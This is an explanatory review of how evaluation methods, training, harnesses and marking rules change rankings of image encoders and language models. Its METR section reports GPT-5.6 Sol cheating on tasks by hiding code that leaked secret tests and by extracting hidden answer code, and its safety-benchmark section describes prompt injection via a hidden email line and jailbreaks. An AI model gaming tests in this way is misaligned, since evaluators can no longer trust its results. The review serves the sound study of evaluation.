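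The masked autoencoder did best at judging distance in computer-drawn scenes. A plausible reason is that filling in missing pixels requires a model to encode where things are, while captions seldom depend on this. Each accuracy comes from only 200 validation images, so a difference of three or four points on any one task could easily be chance.

The usual practice of probing only the final layer can also make an encoder look much weaker than it is. Ramtoula and colleagues built a larger head, a small transformer that can read every layer of a frozen encoder. On structure tasks, such as counting and judging distance, it scored 41.1% using only the last layer of an ImageNet-21K encoder and 60.5% using all twelve. When they repeated the comparison after tuning the encoder by training small added modules, the last layer alone gave 60.7%, about the same as all twelve. Most of the information these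 tasks required was already in the frozen encoder's earlier layers, and tuning made it available in the last one.

They also tested four encoders in two settings, frozen with this larger head and fine-tuned. DINOv2 had the best overall average in both. On the structure tasks, it led SigLIP, a model trained on captions, by 65.0 to 62.6 when frozen but trailed it by 67.4 to 68.2 when fine-tuned. Without two of the eight structure tasks, DINOv2 would have stayed slightly ahead after fine-tuning.

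### Does each method answer a different practical question?

Yuan and colleagues argue that the right method depends on the application. Full fine-tuning produces a separate copy of the encoder for every task, which may take substantial resources. With frozen features, a single pass through one encoder can serve many tasks. Low-rank fine-tuning adds little to store, but each task still requires its own pass. Ramtoula and colleagues found that training a linear probe took a third of the computation of full fine-tuning and 0.6 gigabytes of memory instead of 4.7.

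This is a good reason to have several rankings, as long as each reader uses the one that matches how they plan to use the model. *LaBraM at Scale* compared 26 encoders on 23 brain-signal tasks, and 80 of the 325 pairs (24.6%) changed order between linear probing and full fine-tuning, so a reader who used the wrong ranking could pick the weaker model. For example, CodeBrain led REVE Large by 53.1% to 52.3% with linear probes but trailed it by 53.2% to 55.4% after fine-tuning. The share of pairs that changed order is slightly higher than the 20% that do so on VTAB when a single task replaces the whole suite, although the models are different.

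The choice of method can also change whether pretraining seems worthwhile. In *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026), most pretrained encoders, when fully fine-tuned, beat two small networks designed for brain signals. With linear probes, only five encoders ranked above the better of the two networks.

The defence is less convincing when people treat one evaluation method's ranking as a general measure of quality, because each method hides some weaknesses and strengths. Linear probes understate an encoder's quality when its information is hard to extract or sits in earlier layers. A larger head corrects for this, but it can also compensate for poor features by learning part of the task itself. Full fine-tuning compensates even more, so CoCa's fine-tuned score on Charades doesn't show that its frozen features are nearly useless there.

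A fine-tuned model's score can also hide how fragile the model is when the test data differ from the training data. *Auditing GeoFM Evaluation for Field-Extent Segmentation* (2026) tests models that mark farm fields in satellite images. It gives the frozen and fine-tuned versions of each encoder the same head, so that a stronger head can't explain any difference between them. Across regions, it finds evidence that fine-tuning can distort pretrained features and do worse than leaving them frozen. But in Kenya, where only about 0.1% of the pixels were positive and there were 155 training images, the frozen versions predicted almost no fields.

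*RSPDBench* (2026) gives another reason to freeze the encoder. It aims to measure how much defects in satellite images harm each model, and fine-tuning would mix that effect with the effects of the optimiser, head and image augmentation. Freezing removes some of these influences but not that of the head, which can be large, as the speech and brain-signal results show.

Low-rank fine-tuning is often a good compromise. With 1,000 images per task, a version called Adapter+ averaged 77.6% on VTAB, against 74.2% for full fine-tuning of the same encoder. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025) describes a pathology study that tested four encoders on 20 datasets and found low-rank fine-tuning the most efficient and most effective method. Neither result guarantees that low-rank fine-tuning ranks encoders in the same order as another method.

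### Unequal tuning

Poor training settings cause some of the ranking reversals that seem to come from switching between frozen features and fine-tuning. In *Cryo-Bench*, Kaushik, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested 13 pretrained encoders on six datasets of satellite images of ice and glacial lakes. Each model marks regions on an image and is scored on how well they overlap with the true regions. The team first fine-tuned every encoder with the same learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. They then tried four rates for each encoder and dataset and kept the one that did best on validation data. This table gives average scores for seven of the encoders, with their ranks among the 13 in brackets.

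| Encoder | Frozen | Fine-tuned, one shared rate | Fine-tuned, rates chosen per encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraMind | 67.9 (1) | 67.7 (3) | 70.9 (1) |
| RemoteCLIP | 67.8 (2) | 53.4 (13) | 68.0 (6) |
| DOFA | 67.2 (3) | 65.9 (4) | 69.9 (3) |
| GFM-Swin | 66.5 (4) | 68.0 (1) | 70.1 (2) |
| Scale-MAE | 65.8 (5) | 61.9 (10) | 69.3 (4) |
| CROMA | 62.6 (6) | 60.6 (12) | 68.7 (5) |
| SatlasNet | 58.7 (8) | 67.9 (2) | 67.8 (7) |

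When all the models are fine-tuned at the same learning rate, RemoteCLIP drops from second place with frozen features to last place. It scored 25.3 on images of glacier fronts at that rate, and 58.9 at a rate ten times lower. The shared rate was too high for most of the encoders and probably overwrote useful features. The five models with the best frozen scores lost an average of 2.9 points when fine-tuned, while the five with the worst gained an average of 6.8.

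Kaushik and colleagues report a Spearman's rho of only 0.30 between the ranking with frozen features and the ranking after fine-tuning every model at the same learning rate, and they conclude that a frozen test predicts fine-tuned performance poorly. That correlation includes two networks trained from scratch, whose scores are the same in both rankings. Among the 13 pretrained encoders alone, rho is 0.19, and 33 of the 78 pairs change order. But when the learning rate is chosen separately for each encoder, rho between the frozen and fine-tuned rankings is 0.92, and only 8 pairs change order. On this benchmark, a frozen test predicts well-tuned performance quite accurately, and most of the apparent disagreement came from using a shared learning rate.

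Training settings may not explain every reversal. *LaBraM at Scale* chose them separately, and a quarter of the pairs still changed order. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025), another satellite benchmark, also found that freezing the encoders changed the ranking. But when a comparison uses one learning rate for every encoder, readers can't tell whether a low score comes from a poor encoder or a poor setting.

Banville and colleagues defend using a shared recipe for their brain-signal benchmark. They wanted to measure how useful each model is "out of the box", and argue that a practical model should work under standard settings. This is reasonable to measure, but standard settings still favour some models. They lowered the learning rate for one encoder, BENDR, because its training was otherwise unstable. They also suggest that another, BIOT, may have done badly partly because they gave it a linear head instead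 of the large one its developers had used. A user who follows the developers' recommended recipe for each model is also using it "out of the box".

Tuning the learning rate separately for each model takes more compute, since trying four rates on six datasets requires 24 training runs per model instead of six. In *Cryo-Bench*, the lowest rate tested was selected for most models on several datasets, so an even lower one might have improved them further. Tuning also needs enough validation data. On the sea-ice dataset, which has 51 validation scenes, the selected rate was the best one on the test data for only 40% of models, and tuning lowered the pretrained encoders' scores by an average of 1.5 points.

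Unequal tuning can also affect comparisons with older methods. Kaushik and colleagues report that four tuned encoders have a higher average score than a U-Net, a conventional network trained from scratch. But they use the U-Net's average at the shared rate, which is 69.3. When its rates are chosen the same way as the encoders', the U-Net's average falls to 67.7, mainly because of a poorly chosen rate for sea ice, and seven encoders beat it.

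Teams can also give their own models more chances to score well. The best fine-tuned score in *LaBraM at Scale*, 59.05%, belongs to Atom-L, one of ten encoders the team trained. The team saved several versions of Atom-L during pretraining and reported the one with the highest fine-tuning score on the benchmark. The last version they evaluated scored 57.07%, below the 58.02% of Molecule-H, another of their encoders. The last versions of both still beat every outside competitor, so choosing the highest-scoring version changed only which of the team's own models came first. The team also used test results from one of three training runs to choose settings such as the learning rate, which probably makes all the scores somewhat too high.

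## How do training, prompts and harnesses change the ranking of language models?

Language models can answer in words, so testers don't have to train a head for each task. They can test a model exactly as its developer released it, which is called direct evaluation. This avoids the problem of badly chosen training settings but creates another, because developers have already trained their models on very different data, some of which looks a lot like the tests.

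Suppose that, with enough practice on each test's format, model P would score 70 on each of two maths tests and model Q would score 65. One test is multiple-choice and the other asks for written solutions. Q has practised both formats, but P has seen few multiple-choice questions, which lowers its score on that test by 10 points. P then loses the multiple-choice test by 60 to 65 and wins the written one by 70 to 65, even though it is better at the maths in both. Direct evaluation measures ability and familiarity with the format together, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributes.

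### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish training on the test task from cheating, which is training on the actual test questions. Training on the test task means using knowledge of what the tests are like, for example by adding question-and-answer data to the pretraining data, or by choosing the data mix that gives trial models the best benchmark scores. They consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

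They tested 56 base models, which have had general pretraining but no later training as assistants, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Because developers began to describe such practices in late 2023, they compared models from before and after November 2023 with this equation:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the pretraining compute, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models with the same compute. For each benchmark, they then fine-tuned every model on the same data and estimated θ again. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K.

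| Lead in percentage points | MMLU, before equal training | MMLU, after | GSM8K, before equal training | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with extra practice over the same models without it | 8.6 | 0.6 | 22.3 | 0.6 |

The second row reports a check on the method. The researchers trained copies of the older models for the task, and these copies then led the originals by about as much as the newer models had. Training both groups equally removed this lead.

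The check shows that equal training can cancel an advantage that came from practice. It doesn't prove that practice was the newer models' only advantage, because 600,000 maths examples may also teach an older model some mathematics. This is less of a concern for MMLU, because the training questions used for it mostly test reading comprehension and so can't teach much of the knowledge it tests.

Another experiment changed only the prompt. In the standard versions of HellaSwag and of ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, the tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most likely one as its choice. The prompt doesn't list the options. Newer models had no significant lead in this format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options in the prompt, as MMLU does, the newer models led by roughly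 as much as on MMLU. They were apparently better at multiple-choice tests. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for the lead, since the questions were the same in both formats.

### Giving every model the same training first

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned this correction into a general procedure called train-before-test. For each benchmark, they:

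1. set aside validation data to compare versions of a model;
2. fine-tuned every model on the benchmark's training examples for five passes, separately at three learning rates;
3. kept the version of each model that did best on the validation data;
4. scored that version on the test questions and ranked the models.

The study fine-tuned 61 models from six families, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, on each of 24 benchmarks. This took 4,392 training runs and produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. Choosing the learning rate for each model is fairer than using a shared rate, which distorted the fine-tuned ranking in *Cryo-Bench*.

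The researchers then compared the rankings from different benchmarks. This table gives the average Kendall's tau.

| Rankings compared | Direct evaluation | Train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Pairs of language-understanding benchmarks | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| The two maths benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) with each other benchmark | 0.23 | 0.74 |

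If there are no ties, the first row means that two benchmarks put 24% of model pairs in opposite orders under direct evaluation and 12% after equal training. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Perhaps more surprisingly, the second and third rows show that benchmarks for the same broad skill agreed only slightly better than benchmarks in general until the models had equal training.

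Fine-tuning might create the agreement by making the models more alike. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured the models' perplexity before fine-tuning, using text from 2025 that none of them could have seen in pretraining. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. Among base models, the perplexity ranking agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning at an average tau of 0.78. Most of the order therefore existed before fine-tuning.

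The figure was only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. The test is weaker for these models because instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

Equal familiarity probably doesn't explain all of the rise in agreement. Weak models often guess under direct evaluation, which makes their order on a benchmark partly random, and training lifts many of them above chance. The team also left out six benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, so the method may work less well on some tests. The largest models had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, which made many pairs easy to order. Agreement between rankings of a few similar models would probably be lower than 0.76.

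Zhang and colleagues describe the scores after equal training as essentially reflecting one underlying factor. The main direction of variation accounts for 86% of the variance, up from 70% under direct evaluation. Given the other 14%, a model could still have a real weakness on one benchmark after training for it.

Equal training also affects the trade-off between diversity and stability that Zhang and Hardt described. It makes a suite's ranking more stable by removing much of the disagreement between tasks. Little is lost if that disagreement came from unequal training, but the ranking becomes less useful if it came from different strengths that a user would notice.

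### Equal training without training data

Many benchmarks have no training set, and the choice of a substitute can affect scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small maths model separately on about 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

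Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer to learn the format. It then answers each of the benchmark's own questions several times, and the training rewards answers that match the model's most common answer to that question. The training doesn't use the correct answers to these questions.

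Wang and Heckel applied the method to openly released models from several families. Under direct evaluation, GSM8K and MathQA ranked the models very differently, although both test mathematics. After the reinforcement learning, the two rankings were much more consistent. The evidence is a plot of the models' ranks, so the size of the improvement is hard to compare with the rise from 0.52 to 0.76 in the larger study. GSM8K and its variant GSM-plus-mini gave consistent rankings both before and after the training.

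The method seems less sensitive to the choice of examples than ordinary fine-tuning. With three different starting questions, accuracy on MATH500 varied by less than a point. But switching one question is a smaller change than switching a whole dataset, so comparing this result with the 16-point spread overstates the new method's advantage. The researchers also ran a more convincing check, which tested whether models overfit to the test questions. When they trained on half of MATH500 and tested on the other half, the models scored almost the same on both halves.

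They also compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, with versions that other teams had trained further in mathematical reasoning. In published results, those versions beat the base model by an average of 27 points. After every model had gone through the two stages, the gap nearly vanished, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept its lead.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. The reward supports this conclusion because it is based on the model's own most common answers, which contain little new information about mathematics. But some of the other versions had also been trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems. The base model may have caught up through a simpler form of the same training, in which case the gains were real but easy to reproduce. The result doesn't settle whether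 to call the base model's gain "familiarity" or "reasoning".

### Who needs a ranking after equal training?

Most people use a language model as its developer released it. For them, a model already trained on a task is better at that task, and giving every model the same training before testing would hide a difference they care about. Zhang and colleagues accept this, and recommend direct evaluation for judging whether a model is ready to use and train-before-test for judging its potential after further training.

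They also argue that direct evaluation can mislead people who don't plan to train a model. No benchmark exactly matches a real application, and benchmarks meant to test the same skill rank models differently, so a buyer can't tell which ranking to trust. This is a fair criticism of public leaderboards, but giving every model the same training before ranking them doesn't solve the buyer's problem, because the ranking can't show how the models would do on the buyer's work without that training. The buyer could find out by trying the models on a sample of that work.

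Train-before-test is much more useful to a developer choosing a base model to adapt. As with linear probes and fine-tuning for image encoders, the best ranking comes from models prepared the way the reader will prepare them.

The larger practical obstacle is that both the original method and the reinforcement-learning version change a model's weights, which some commercial providers don't easily allow. Zhang and colleagues say that the problem lies with the provider, and that this kind of evaluation would give providers a reason to permit fine-tuning. Even if they are right, organisers can't rank a closed model this way without the provider's help. The study's largest model has 14 billion parameters, so it is also unknown whether equal training would make the rankings of frontier models agree.

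### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A closed model's score can still depend on how testers run it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games in two results released on the same day, and the main difference between the two runs was the harness.

In the Standard harness, the model can write notes and carry them through a game, but its other reasoning disappears after each step. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning from one request to the next. It also uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation so the model can continue from the summary. Memory matters a great deal in these games because a player has to learn the rules from the results of earlier moves.

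| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different effort settings. Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

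Comparisons between models should use Astra's 62.7%, because ARC Prize runs models from different companies through the same Standard harness. In that harness, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, as ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8%. The 99.9%, which OpenAI gave in its launch announcement, shows what Astra can do with features that OpenAI designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely shared comparison, also made in TNW's own launch coverage, set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. That comparison ranks the two models correctly but exaggerates Astra's lead, which is 55 points in the Standard harness.

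#### Is the same harness fair to every model?

OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning, so the model had to work out each game afresh after every action. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much output.

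OpenAI argues that testers should use these settings because its own products do. That is a good reason to use them when measuring what customers will get, but a weaker one when ranking models, because a ranking also needs a score for each rival under that rival's preferred settings.

The claim that Sol had overtaken Claude Opus 5, by 38.3% to 30.2%, compares scores from different harnesses and different sets of games. Sol's score was on the public games, while Opus 5's official score was on a set that ARC Prize keeps partly private. The public games seem easier for Sol, which scored 13.3% on them in the official harness but 7.8% on the partly private set.

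The official comparison may not have been fair either. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to Sol through an older interface that lacked features available to Claude. If it had, the two models ran under different conditions. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that testers may use general settings open to all customers, but not a harness built for the benchmark. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considers it acceptable if the settings and the cost are clear.

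ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses. Strands Agents, a project that develops agent software, says that Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with the project's harness. The figure deserves caution because the project is reporting on its own product. If the figure is correct, both Opus 5 and Astra can score close to 100% with a suitable harness, and the 32-point gap between them exists only under the Standard conditions, so readers need to know which harness produced each score.

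### An audit of cybersecurity benchmarks

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case because its games depend heavily on memory. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar effects in more ordinary tests. It audits eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions in 23 tasks, using ten models: two proprietary, four general open-weight and four specialised in cybersecurity.

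The audit treats a benchmark score as the result of five steps. The organisers choose the questions, turn them into prompts, run the model, extract and mark its answers, and combine the marks. A choice at any step can change the score while the model stays the same. The audit found 15 recurring kinds of failure.

The RedSage-Bench harness stops a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so the harness cut it off before it answered. Letting the model finish, and removing the reasoning before marking, raised its score by 85.9 points.

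Failures of that size are uncommon, and this one affected only one of the ten models. Different rules for extracting the answer changed one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change among the eight affected models was 1.3. Changing the prompt style shifted all ten models' scores, by a median of 7 points and at most 40.

#### Similar tasks with different rankings

CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both test how well models work with threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their methods. Berriche and colleagues compared two pairs of similar tasks from these benchmarks and found that the model rankings agreed only weakly, with a tau of 0.29 for one pair and 0.24 for the other. A tau of 0.29 means that about 16 of the 45 pairs of models are in opposite orders on the two tasks.

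The researchers attribute most of the disagreement to incompatible marking rules. One task may give partial credit for an incomplete answer while its counterpart marks it wrong. Attackers often have several names, and only some tasks accept an alias.

Both correlations are very uncertain because they are based on only ten models. Two random orders of ten models would have a tau of 0.29 or more about one time in seven. There is good evidence that these similar tasks rank the models differently, but the true agreement could be a fair amount higher or lower than 0.29.

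The audit also found that a single direction accounts for 95% of the variance in scores across the 23 tasks. This is compatible with the weak agreement between the tasks' rankings, because variance depends mostly on large gaps between models, while a rank correlation counts every pair equally, including pairs with almost identical scores. Strong models can outscore weak ones across the tasks even if the order within each group changes from task to task.

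#### One harness for all eight benchmarks

Berriche and colleagues then ran the models through a common harness, keeping the questions and correct answers the same. The harness standardised the prompts, generation settings and marking rules wherever the benchmarks allowed. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark.

That is a large move in a list of ten, although each model had eight chances to move that far. The result also doesn't show that the new rankings are correct, and the researchers describe their harness as a diagnostic tool. The harness uses a judge model to recognise right answers in any format, because none of the eight benchmarks is meant to test whether models follow a format. A security team that feeds a model's answers directly into other software might reasonably prefer a stricter rule, because it couldn't use answers in the wrong format.

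### How should a tester count cheating?

Marking rules can matter even more on long tasks, because a model may reach the required result in a forbidden way. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, met this problem in June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

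METR says a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task rules out. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

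| How METR counts cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, which is its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all: it discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that Sol could not have solved the task by permitted means, which is probably too harsh in some cases. Counting it as a success assumes that Sol could have, which is probably too generous in others. Discarding these attempts avoids both assumptions, but it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the interval becomes very wide.

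How METR treats cheating affects Sol's rank as well as its score. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a score of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At over 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. Because models cheat at different rates, even applying the same rule to every model will change some scores much more than others.

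METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It relied partly on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It also believes the harness's prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If different wording had led Sol to cheat less, the three estimates would have been closer together.

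## Do safety benchmarks agree on which model is safer?

METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ because testers had to decide what counts as success. Safety benchmark results similarly depend on what counts as "safe", a word that covers several kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Benchmarks | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | AgentHarm, HarmBench | How little harmful work the model does when a user asks for it |
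| Resisting injected instructions | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | How seldom the model obeys commands that an attacker has hidden in an email, web page or tool output |
| Recognising danger | R-Judge | How well the model labels stored records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe |
| Not refusing harmless requests | XSTest | How often the model answers requests that only look dangerous |

Suppose a model refuses every harmful request from its user, but obeys a hidden line in an email that tells it to forward the user's messages. Forwarding messages doesn't look harmful in itself, so training the model to refuse harmful requests may not have helped. A benchmark of harmful requests should rank this model high and a benchmark of injected instructions should rank it low, and both rankings would be correct. But a developer or buyer who took either score as a measure of safety in general would be misled.

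### Eighteen models on three benchmarks

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested whether a developer choosing between models can use one safety benchmark's score in place of another's. They ran the official code for R-Judge, InjecAgent, AgentHarm and AgentDojo on up to 22 models from nine developers. Only five models completed AgentDojo, too few for a useful comparison, but 18 had usable scores on the other three benchmarks.

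This table shows seven of the 18, with their ranks in brackets. Specificity is the share of safe records that a model correctly labels safe. All three scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 (18) | 0.32 (17) | 0.89 (1) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.40 (15) | 0.77 (11) | 0.81 (2) |
| o3-mini | 0.97 (1) | 0.87 (6) | 0.77 (4) |
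| Nova-Lite | 0.94 (2) | 0.88 (5) | 0.76 (5) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 (4) | 0.76 (12) | 0.61 (8) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 (6) | 0.94 (1) | 0.42 (13) |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 (14) | 0.81 (9) | 0.24 (17) |

Llama-3.1-8B has the best AgentHarm score but the worst specificity on R-Judge, where it called 96% of the safe records unsafe. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect poor tool use rather than safety. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. On InjecAgent, the same model gave usable output for only 116 of 300 items, the fewest of any model.

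The benchmarks partly agree. Both o3-mini and Nova-Lite are in the top six on all three, so a developer who wanted a model that did reasonably well on every benchmark could have chosen either.

The rankings also depend on how testers treat unusable output. The InjecAgent scores above exclude it, and Llama-3.1-8B trails Gemini 2.5 Flash by 31.9% to 71.0%. If unusable output counted as safe, Llama would lead by 73.7% to 71.3%. An invalid command does no damage, but few people would consider an agent safe to choose just because it can't produce a valid one.

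#### A trade-off that disappeared

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety (Spearman's rho = +0.02). When they had tested only seven models, rho was −0.64, which suggested that models that avoided harmful tasks were worse at recognising harmless actions.

The team then drew random sets of seven models from the 18. In a quarter of these sets, rho was at least 0.5 or at most −0.5, about as often as for two random orders of seven models. The later figure is also imprecise, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models are left out. The evidence doesn't support a trade-off, but it can't rule out a modest relationship in either direction.

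A shortage of test items probably isn't why the benchmarks disagree. When Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's items into random halves, the models' scores on the two halves correlated at 0.93 or more. But they ran each model only once per benchmark, so they couldn't measure how much the scores vary between runs. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and the benchmarks may disagree more or less about current ones.

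#### How "always unsafe" beats five models

R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that the model identifies.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1. Its precision is p, the share of records that really are unsafe, so

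F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

In the version of R-Judge that the team used, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe (p = 0.527), so the program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 of 0.690. That is higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. o3-mini scored 0.702, only 0.012 more than the program, even though it recognised 97% of the safe records and the program recognised none.

The program's score also depends on the share of unsafe records in the benchmark. If 80% of the records were unsafe, it would score 0.889 with the same useless answer.

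Specificity has the opposite flaw, because a program that always answers "safe" gets a perfect 1. Balanced accuracy, the average of specificity and recall, gives 0.5 to any program that always gives the same answer. On that measure Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.52 and ranks second from last, so the choice of specificity doesn't fully explain its poor result on R-Judge.

#### Agreement between similar tests

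If safety benchmarks disagree because they measure different things, two that measure the same thing should agree. Wang and colleagues tested this by taking harmful requests from another benchmark, StrongREJECT, and putting them inside three published jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals. Models that did well on AgentHarm also tended to do well on this test, with a correlation (rho) of 0.72 across 19 models after adjusting for general knowledge, as measured by MMLU and GPQA.

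The association between AgentHarm and the jailbreak results is encouraging but imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Two other models had no usable AgentHarm result, and if both had scored 0.90, the interval would include zero. R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent were not significantly associated with the jailbreak results (−0.11 and +0.21, respectively).

### Twelve newer models

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reported weak agreement between four safety benchmarks across 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The benchmarks were AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent breaks legal or ethical rules under pressure to meet a target.

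Li and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the benchmarks rank the models in the same order. When there are no ties, W equals one minus Zhang and Hardt's diversity. For four random rankings, W averages 0.25. Across the 11 models with complete results, they found a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94) and concluded that the four rankings were essentially unrelated.

That result calls for caution. Ten of the 11 models scored exactly zero on InjecAgent, meaning no attack succeeded, so it hardly ranks them. Recalculating W from the published scores, with tied models sharing a rank, gives about 0.19 with or without InjecAgent, which is still below the average for random rankings.

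The AgentDojo scores are a bigger concern. According to the published table, every attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none did on InjecAgent, which also tests injected instructions. Grok 4.20, the least safe of the 11 models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, appears as the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues explain that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones, and point out that the models rank similarly across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces.

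Alternatively, the column may be reversed. Li and colleagues calculated the attack success rate as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score. If that score already recorded successful attacks, the subtraction would have ranked the safest models as the least safe. The rankings across workplaces would be equally consistent either way. Reversing the column raises W from 0.19 to about 0.56, which would be moderate agreement. Until someone checks the raw results, the overall W is weak evidence that safety benchmarks disagree.

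Benchmarks other than AgentDojo also disagree with one another. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 6% on AgentHarm's measure of harmful work, but on ODCV-Bench Claude broke the rules in 12% of runs and Gemini in 45%. The 95% intervals for those two rates are far apart. Llama 4 Maverick had by far the highest attack success rate on InjecAgent, at 42%, but the second-lowest rate of rule-breaking on ODCV-Bench, at 16%.

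### How many of the requests are harmful?

A suite can also test refusal of harmful requests and over-refusal, which is refusing harmless ones, and combine them in one score. The ranking then depends on the mix. Suppose that model P refuses 60% of harmful requests and answers 98% of harmless ones, while model Q refuses 95% and answers 70%. If a share h of the requests is harmful and every correct response earns one point, their average scores are

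P: 0.60h + 0.98(1 − h) = 0.98 − 0.38h

Q: 0.95h + 0.70(1 − h) = 0.70 + 0.25h

| Share of harmful requests | P | Q | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.904 | 0.750 | P |
| 44.4% | 0.811 | 0.811 | Tie |
| 50% | 0.790 | 0.825 | Q |
| 80% | 0.676 | 0.900 | Q |
| 100% | 0.600 | 0.950 | Q |

The two models tie when harmless requests make up about 44% of the suite (0.98 − 0.38h = 0.70 + 0.25h, so h = 0.28/0.63). An organiser can move P from second place to first by adding enough harmless requests, without either model changing.

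Many benchmarks are like the last row of the table. Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued, 24 report only safety, and just one explicitly measures over-refusal. A model that refused everything would get full marks on a benchmark with only harmful requests.

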